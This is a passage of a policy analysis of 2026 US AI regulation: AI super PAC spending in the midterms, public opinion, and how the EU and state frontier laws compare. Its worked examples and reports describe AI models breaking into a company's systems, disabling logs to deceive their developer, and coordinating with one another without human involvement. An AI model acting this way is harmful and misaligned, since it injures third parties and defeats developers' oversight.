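*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide updated on 6 November, reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million for and against congressional candidates. Groups that wanted stronger rules spent $44.4 million of this, and the industry side spent $27.9 million. Another tracker, which Stan cites, puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats.

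The lower count may miss some of Leading the Future's spending. Its super PACs had spent $24.7 million by July, and the network put about $10 million into the general election, which suggests a total near $35 million. Even at that total, the side that wanted stronger rules spent more. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank.

These figures leave out most of the money aimed at state politics. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* reports that Meta put $45 million into a super PAC to fight state AI bills and was putting $65 million into two others. The total, $110 million, is more than all the AI super PACs spent on Congress by either count. Since states have passed the only American statutes on frontier AI, Meta's money could matter more than the better-known spending on Congress.

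Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) makes the general case against this spending, counting over $180 million in donations from AI developers, executives and investors before the midterms. It argues that such money affects who can run for office and what they do once elected, and that donors then press their case through lobbyists. The concern is reasonable, but the total combines money from OpenAI's side and Anthropic's side, so it shows how much the industry cares about politics but not which way the money pushed policy.

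### The Bores race

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assembly member behind the RAISE Act. He ran for the Manhattan House seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. Leading the Future made him its first target and released an ad against him in late 2025, months before the June 2026 Democratic primary.

Bores used the attack in his own campaign. He told NOTUS that for people who wanted control over AI policy, $100 million was "just a [venture capital] investment", because the returns could be trillions. As the race went on, each network shared a poll suggesting its side was doing well. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* found it very unclear whether the first $2.55 million of spending had made any difference.

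By the end, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge's analysis of campaign records gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million. That was a large share of what the two networks spent on every primary in the country:

21.3 ÷ 50.7 ≈ 42%

Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten its main target while spending little more than half as much as its opponents. The result might make state legislators more wary of sponsoring similar laws.

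But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry didn't gain an obvious ally in Congress. Bores's defeat is also hard to attribute to the ads, because voters had other reasons to prefer one Democrat to another. Public First's money wasn't enough to elect him, but Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Bores was a strange target for a network with so much OpenAI-linked money. By August, OpenAI's policy chief wanted New York's law to help form a national standard. The original RAISE Act was tougher than the final version, which explains some of the hostility, but the network kept attacking Bores after the state had agreed to weaken the bill.

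### The results in November

After June, Leading the Future became cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout".

Leading the Future spent more to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than it did on any other candidate. Stan puts the amount at $4.8 million, although Gage finds only $3.2 million in federal records. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

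According to Gage, the Guardrails Alliance is a newer super PAC that draws on tech workers and teachers' unions and campaigns against candidates it considers too close to the industry.

| Network | Won | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates Leading the Future backed | Jared Moskowitz (D, Florida 25th), and others in safe seats | Graham (R, South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (R, Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (R, North Carolina 1st) |
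| Candidates Public First backed | Manny Rutinel (D, Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (D, Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (D, Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (D, California 11th), Pete Ricketts (R, Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (R, Texas 35th), Rhett Marques (R, Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (R, Florida 25th), Alex Mealer (R, Texas 9th) |
| Candidates the Guardrails Alliance opposed | None | Jon Husted (R, Ohio Senate), Flint, Jay Feely (R, Arizona 1st), Buckhout, Jimmy Gomez (D, California 34th) |

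A candidate's party predicts these results much better than the network that backed the candidate. Public First's listed Democrats all won, and most of its Republicans lost. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were all Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the Democratic wave, which is especially true of the Guardrails Alliance's perfect record. The defeat of Gomez, a Democrat, is a little more informative because the wave doesn't explain it.

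Sources also differ on how many close races Leading the Future entered. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) counts only South Carolina, while Gage counts three. Buckhout's race may explain part of the difference, because *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) lists the network's $509,000 for her as primary spending.

Wiener's victory may matter most for frontier AI law, because he wrote S.B. 1047 and S.B. 53 and will now sit in the House. But he ran in a Democratic part of California, so Public First can't take much credit for a Democrat winning there in November.

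### Why a win rate proves little

In July the networks' records looked far better. According to CNBC, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Its candidates had therefore won 96% of the decided races, but a group can achieve such a rate without changing any results.

Suppose a super PAC backs 20 candidates who each have a 90% chance of winning and five who each have an even chance. If its money has no effect at all, it should still expect this many wins:

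(20 × 0.9) + (5 × 0.5) = 20.5

It could then advertise an 82% win rate. White found a similar pattern in crypto politics in 2024, when one industry group endorsed 39 candidates, 32 of whom already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

AI and crypto super PACs look less successful when measured by money instead of seats. White's *Election results* reports that they got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. But 28% of the money they spent on those primaries went to the losing side. They spent small sums on many easy races and large sums on a few hard ones, which they lost more often.

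Donors can still benefit from backing a sure winner, because a member of Congress may remember who helped and take that donor's call even if the help wasn't needed. White thinks super PACs spend on near-certain winners partly to buy or reward this kind of loyalty. Evidence of whether this works would have to come from what members do with bills, not from election results. So far Congress hasn't passed the law the industry wants.

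### What donors got from Washington

The case for donor influence is stronger for the White House than for Congress. NOTUS reports that technology leaders gave President Trump money and flattery, and that he then acted against state AI laws and let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. The timing doesn't prove that the donations caused either decision, since Trump and several advisers already favoured light regulation. Congress didn't give the industry the moratorium on state AI laws it wanted, rejecting the idea twice in 2025, even though Leading the Future's planned spending was public by the second attempt.

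Donors didn't get everything they wanted from the White House either. NOTUS describes Brockman as a major donor to Trump, yet in June 2026 officials pressed OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Donations may shape a president's general approach more than they protect a company once officials see a security threat.

The AI industry's main hope in Congress was that legislators would fear its campaign spending, and the election probably reduced that fear. The crypto industry spent more than $64 million in Ohio to stop Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, and he won anyway. White argues that legislators now have much less reason to fear such groups. AI donors had copied the crypto industry's strategy, so the result hurts them too. In October, before the votes were counted, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

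Public First's existence also weakened the threat. In late 2025 danieleth argued that a politician who faces rich donors on both sides can more easily side with the voters, who mostly want regulation. In the same post, danieleth predicted that a fight between two networks would draw attention to AI, and Bores later described much the same effect. Carson made a similar point when he told NOTUS that his side had $50 million and 85% of public opinion, against the industry's $100 million and 15%. Those percentages were campaign rhetoric, but the polls do favour his side.

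### What voters think about AI

A 2025 Gallup poll cited by NOTUS found that 80% of Americans supported AI safety even if it meant developing AI more slowly. This question is more useful than asking whether people want AI to be safe, because it includes a tradeoff. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly.

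A September 2026 Quinnipiac poll found that 73% of Americans were "very" or "somewhat" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, which doesn't mean that they all expect a catastrophe. The general finding doesn't depend on one pollster's wording, since Our World in Data compared five surveys in November and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one.

None of these questions measures how much people care about AI regulation compared with, say, food prices. A voter can want safety testing and still choose a candidate because of healthcare. Public opinion favoured regulation throughout 2025, but Congress passed no frontier AI law that year, so public support alone was evidently not enough to produce one.

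Data centres were different because people could vote on them directly. Stan and Gage both report that voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. But a vote against a data centre because of electricity bills doesn't show whether the voter wants the government to test whether AI models could help people make biological weapons.

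### Two readings of the election

Hashim, writing for the newsletter Transformer the day after the vote, argues that AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. But Hashim thinks the result made a strong frontier AI law much more likely, and predicts one in the first few months of 2027. It would be tougher than the FRONTIER Act, requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models and preempting less state law.

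The law firm WilmerHale, in its advice to companies, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), agrees that AI will be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, and it puts investigations first. It expects Democrats to use hearings and subpoenas to ask how companies test and monitor their models, and whether staffing changes have affected the independence of CAISSI, the federal testing centre. They may also ask about companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project.

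WilmerHale's prediction about investigations is safer than predicting a strong law. To reach 60 Senate votes, a strong law would need four Republicans if Democrats hold 56 seats, or five if they hold the 55 in WilmerHale's count. Trump would also have to sign it.

Hashim gives two main reasons why he might. Trump could blame his advisers for the defeat and replace them, and AI companies could soften their opposition to avoid angering Congress and a possible Democratic president in 2029. The second reason partly supports the view that companies matter, because even on this optimistic account a strong law is easier to pass when the companies it covers stop fighting it.

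The campaign also gave Congress a less specific mandate than Hashim's prediction suggests. WilmerHale reports that candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, rising utility bills and children's use of chatbots. A new member who wants to act on these concerns might start with a law on chatbots or data centres, neither of which would require anyone to test a frontier model before release.

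## The facts on which the rival views turn

People who disagree about whether the United States leads in AI safety regulation mostly agree on the relevant laws and dates. Some of their disputes are about what words mean, so new evidence won't settle them. Others are about facts, such as whether a law has changed any developer's behavior, and the evidence on those is thin but growing.

### Whether state law counts as national leadership

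The case for counting state law depends on where developers work and sell. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions most able to bind frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three state laws together already work as a national standard.

But the national government opposes these state laws. If France had passed Europe's only frontier AI law over the European Commission's objections, Mistral would have to obey it, but few people would say that the EU led the world. California has far more power over the industry than France would, but the comparison is still fair as to who deserves the credit. State law supports the claim that American law binds the leading developers, but not the claim that the United States government leads.

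The factual question is whether the California and New York laws will last. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them prime targets for a federal challenge. We would learn more from a court ruling on one of them, or a federal statute overriding them, than from another argument about definitions.

### Whether unpublished testing counts as regulation

The federal testing framework of August 2026 has no public text and no known penalty for ignoring it, so "cooperation" describes it better than "regulation".

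What happens to a developer that refuses a test is still unknown. If one refused and still released its model on schedule, testing would be voluntary in practice as well as on paper. If the government instead responded within days with an export-control directive like the one it sent to Anthropic, it would have something close to a licensing system. Even a compulsory test would leave gaps because, as CSIS points out, a check before release covers a model at only one point in time.

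### One developer under each set of rules

A worked example makes the difference in coverage easier to see. Take a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and sells it in both Europe and the United States:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 36% of the threshold in the three state laws. The training run passes the European threshold when it is little more than a quarter complete:

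10²⁵ ÷ (3.6 × 10²⁵) ≈ 0.28

The state frontier laws place no duties on this company. Its revenue exceeds their $500 million threshold, but that threshold matters only for a developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. California also counts later training toward that total, so the company could use another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning before the law applied.

Suppose the same company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. At 400 billion parameters, the model would need about 83 trillion tokens, so the company would more likely make the model bigger too. The training compute would be 20 times the European threshold and twice the American one.

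| | Model at 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Model at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Notification, evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and security | The same |
| California | None | Published framework, transparency reports and incident reports |
| New York (from 2027) | None | As in California, plus a disclosure statement and fees |
| Illinois (fully from 2028) | None | As in New York, plus a yearly audit |
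| Federal government | Voluntary testing only | Voluntary testing only |

The larger model triggers all of the company's American duties but adds nothing to its European ones. The American duties also depend on revenue. If the company earned $400 million, the states would require only a basic transparency report, incident reports and honest statements about catastrophic risk, even for the larger model. Its European duties would stay the same. The EU is therefore much stricter than the states with a well-funded start-up that has little revenue, but the two systems are closer in strictness for a high-revenue developer at the frontier.

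### One break-in under each set of rules

Suppose the larger model, while doing a task for a user, breaks into a payroll company and copies its customers' bank details. Nobody is hurt, and the damage comes to $40 million. The developer learns on 1 March 2028 that its model was involved.

If the developer has signed the EU's code, it must send a first report by 6 March. The safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the breach. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving the incident.

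The three states would probably not require a report. As LawAI notes, three of their four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm, and $40 million is 4% of the damage that counts as a catastrophe. The fourth category would apply if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk, perhaps by disabling the logs that would have revealed the break-in. New York and Illinois would then require a report by 4 March, and California by 16 March.

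The state definitions do not depend on how large or sophisticated an attack is. The attack on Hugging Face involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to the public broadcaster KQED. California's emergency office told the news site Mission Local that S.B. 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for the theft of an AI company's payroll records, but it is a poor reason to leave out a break-in by the company's own model. LawAI is less certain than the state that the law excluded the hack, and calls the answer "far from clear".

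The states don't always require a report when someone dies. If a criminal told a model to attack a hospital and one patient died, the EU code would allow ten days to report the death, or two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations. The states would not require a report, because the model followed its user's instructions and one death does not count as a catastrophe under their laws. If the model attacked the hospital on its own, the states would treat the attack as a deadly loss of control. They would then require a report within 24 hours if other patients were in immediate danger, which is faster than the EU code requires.

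The states would require nothing of the developer if the smaller model did any of this, regardless of how many people died. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below its threshold.

When the law does not require a company to report, the public depends on what the company chooses to disclose. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face hack, but Mission Local reported that they agreed not to look into whether the company had acted properly given what it knew and when it knew it.

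### Coverage or audits

The EU has a lower compute threshold than the states, so it covers more models, and it also defines an incident more widely. The wider definition probably mattered more in 2026, because the companies known to have disclosed break-ins by their models that year were large enough to pass the states' revenue test easily. They included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* adds Meta. Nobody outside the companies can be sure that the threshold mattered less without knowing how much computation each model took.

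Audits have no track record yet, since the first in Illinois are due in 2028. An audit might not have caught OpenAI's incomplete monitoring before the hack unless the company's framework had promised full monitoring. CSIS also worries that duties and penalties for evaluators could discourage independent researchers from doing evaluations.

Based on the evidence from 2026, a state that could change only one thing should widen its definition of an incident. New findings could change that judgment. The case for covering more models would be stronger if a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations proved dangerous. If auditors in Illinois found a company quietly ignoring its own safety tests, that would strengthen the case for auditors.

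### Who copied whom

The Brussels effect depends on the EU's market power and works in two steps. A company that wants to sell in Europe may find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to make a separate product for each market. A company that does so then has a reason to ask its own government for the same rules, because it already pays to comply with them and its local rivals don't.

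Several lawyers see California following the European Union on AI regulation. Fine, a privacy lawyer, argues that the state "has once again followed suit" with S.B. 53, as it did with privacy law. MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026* says the Brussels effect has returned, although its first example is a law on companion chatbots.

The best evidence is a letter that OpenAI sent to California in 2025. According to PYMNTS, the company had just announced that it would sign the EU's code, and it asked the state to treat developers that signed such a code as complying with California's own rules. That is close to what the theory predicts. But the legislature didn't agree, and the final text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lets a developer substitute only a federal standard, and only for incident reporting.

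The dates don't fit the theory well either. Biden's order set its threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, and CSIS considers the order the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI. Senator Scott Wiener announced S.B. 53's transparency rules on 9 July 2025, one day before the Commission published the final code. Californians could have read earlier drafts of the code, so the dates don't rule out borrowing. But Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the expert group that Governor Newsom had convened.

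CSIS thinks the American and European rules developed in parallel, because the same people and companies worked on both. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, helped write the California Report and was vice-chair of the EU code's working group on transparency. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes a theory that fits this account better than the Brussels effect does. In that theory, the AI Act is one approach among several, and governments interact more cooperatively.

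The European and American rules also both borrowed from developers' earlier voluntary safety frameworks, and they agree most closely on the practices those frameworks had already established. They differ much more on which harms count and what officials can do about them. A government copying Brussels would presumably have copied more of those provisions.

States have clearly copied one another's AI safety legislation. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's bill unless she could replace its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

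The Brussels effect could still appear in what companies do. OpenAI already uses one document to explain how it complies with both California's law and the EU's. The evidence would be much stronger if developers ran the European code's evaluations on models they didn't sell in Europe.

### Whether the rules have changed what developers do

The most direct evidence comes from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Eight of the revisions came with the company's own account of the revision. For 64% of the material changes in those eight, someone who read only that account would not have learned that the commitment had changed and in which direction. In about half of these cases, the account mentioned the general subject without identifying the change, and in the rest it gave no clue.

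S.B. 53 has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks since 1 January 2026. If the law had made revisions easier to follow, the share of silent changes should have fallen. Instead it rose slightly between the three revisions before that date and the five after it:

92 ÷ 153 ≈ 60%

160 ÷ 239 ≈ 67%

Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made matters worse, and Zhu doesn't claim that it did. One of the five later revisions came from Naver, a South Korean company that California's law may not cover, although leaving it out doesn't change the rounded figure. The result does count against the idea that the law quickly made companies more open about what they had changed. A likely reason is that a justification explains why a framework changed without listing the changes, and Zhu would require companies to list them.

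Zhu also found that 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. For example, Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research had referred to progress at about twice the rate of 2020 to 2024, but the new version referred only to acceleration from "historical rates". The company described its thresholds as "sharpened" in its announcement. These findings depend partly on judgment, since language models helped code the changes and no second person coded them independently.

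To comply with S.B. 53, Anthropic wrote a separate framework that went through four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. In it, Anthropic promises to publish a justification within 30 days of a material update, in wording almost identical to the law's. But Anthropic withdrew the first three versions, so outsiders can't check its list of changes against them. xAI revised its own framework in June 2026, making 44 material changes by Zhu's count, and published no account of them. Zhu doesn't accuse xAI of breaking the law, but if xAI uses this framework to comply with S.B. 53, California's attorney general could reasonably ask why it didn't publish a justification.

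It is harder to tell whether companies run different tests or make different decisions about release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter of the EU's code goes "far beyond current industry practices", so full compliance should require real changes. CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' existing frameworks matched the code quite well. Both could be right if the frameworks covered the code's subjects in less depth.

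*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined a much wider group of developers, those who publish on Hugging Face. It found 1,394 cards (pages describing uploads) that mentioned the AI Act. Of these, 1,128 (81%) had only short statements about compliance and responsibility, which don't explain how anyone complies. Most of the publishers are presumably far from the frontier, and a company can comply without naming the Act, so the finding is weak evidence about the largest developers.

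An early dispute in California suggests why breaches are hard to prove. In February 2026 critics accused OpenAI of releasing a model without following its own safety plan. OpenAI replied that the plan's wording was "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026), an article on the small website Intelligibberish. Nathan Calvin of Encode complained that the company was blaming the wording instead of admitting a breach. Stelling and colleagues had already noted that it was legally unclear what counts as a violation. If courts accept ambiguity as a defence, companies will have even more reason to write vague plans.

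The clearest sign that regulation has changed companies' conduct is that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This is not conclusive, because OpenAI also told the public and so might have told the EU without the law. The company paused training and added monitoring after the hack rather than after a new law. Regulators could settle whether the rules changed conduct by comparing companies' internal test records from before and after the rules took effect. The AI Office can already demand such information, and auditors in Illinois will be able to see some of it from 2028.

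### Incidents, advocacy and money compared

The three explanations of American policy make different predictions, which helps in judging them.

| Explanation | When rules should appear | What they should contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | Soon after something alarming happens | Duties aimed at what went wrong |
| Advocacy | When officials are looking for ideas | Text that resembles earlier proposals by researchers and campaigners |
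| Money | When the main companies stop objecting | Few duties that those companies find costly |

It takes two of these explanations to account for S.B. 53. Its transparency rules followed an expert report and came a year before the hack on Hugging Face, as the advocacy explanation predicts. The bill then lost its audit requirement and several other duties in negotiations, as the money explanation predicts.

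The Illinois audit requirement is harder to explain. Governor Pritzker signed it into law ten days before Hugging Face reported the break-in, so the break-in can't explain it, though the Mythos announcement may have helped. The requirement passed over trade groups' opposition but with Anthropic's and OpenAI's support, so it fits the money explanation only if the leading companies' consent matters more than the wider industry's.

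Some events fit two explanations equally well. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had once opposed, according to The Next Web. By then, its staff had revealed that the models in the hack had worked together through message boards without human involvement (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI may have learned from the incident, or it may have wanted a stronger law that would also bind its rivals and a chance to influence what that law required.

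On 4 September, Wiener, Bores and the Illinois representative Daniel Didech called the hack a "warning shot" and urged AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). All three had long supported regulation and used the hack to argue for it. Six companies signed the White House accord 25 days later, but there is no evidence that the appeal caused it.

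Incidents best explain when federal politicians became interested. Advocacy explains much of what the bills contain, and company objections explain many of the deletions. Campaign spending explains the least so far, given how the close races went. These conclusions rest on three state laws and a handful of federal proposals, so few that someone committed to any one explanation could make most of them fit it.

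California could provide a better test if it reconsiders its definition of a critical safety incident. An amendment covering break-ins without injuries would fit the incident explanation. If legislators also restored the audits they removed in 2025, advocates would have a good claim to the credit. If they adopted only what OpenAI requested, the company's influence would be the more plausible explanation. The vote alone might not show which explanation is right, so it would also be necessary to know who proposed and who opposed each amendment.
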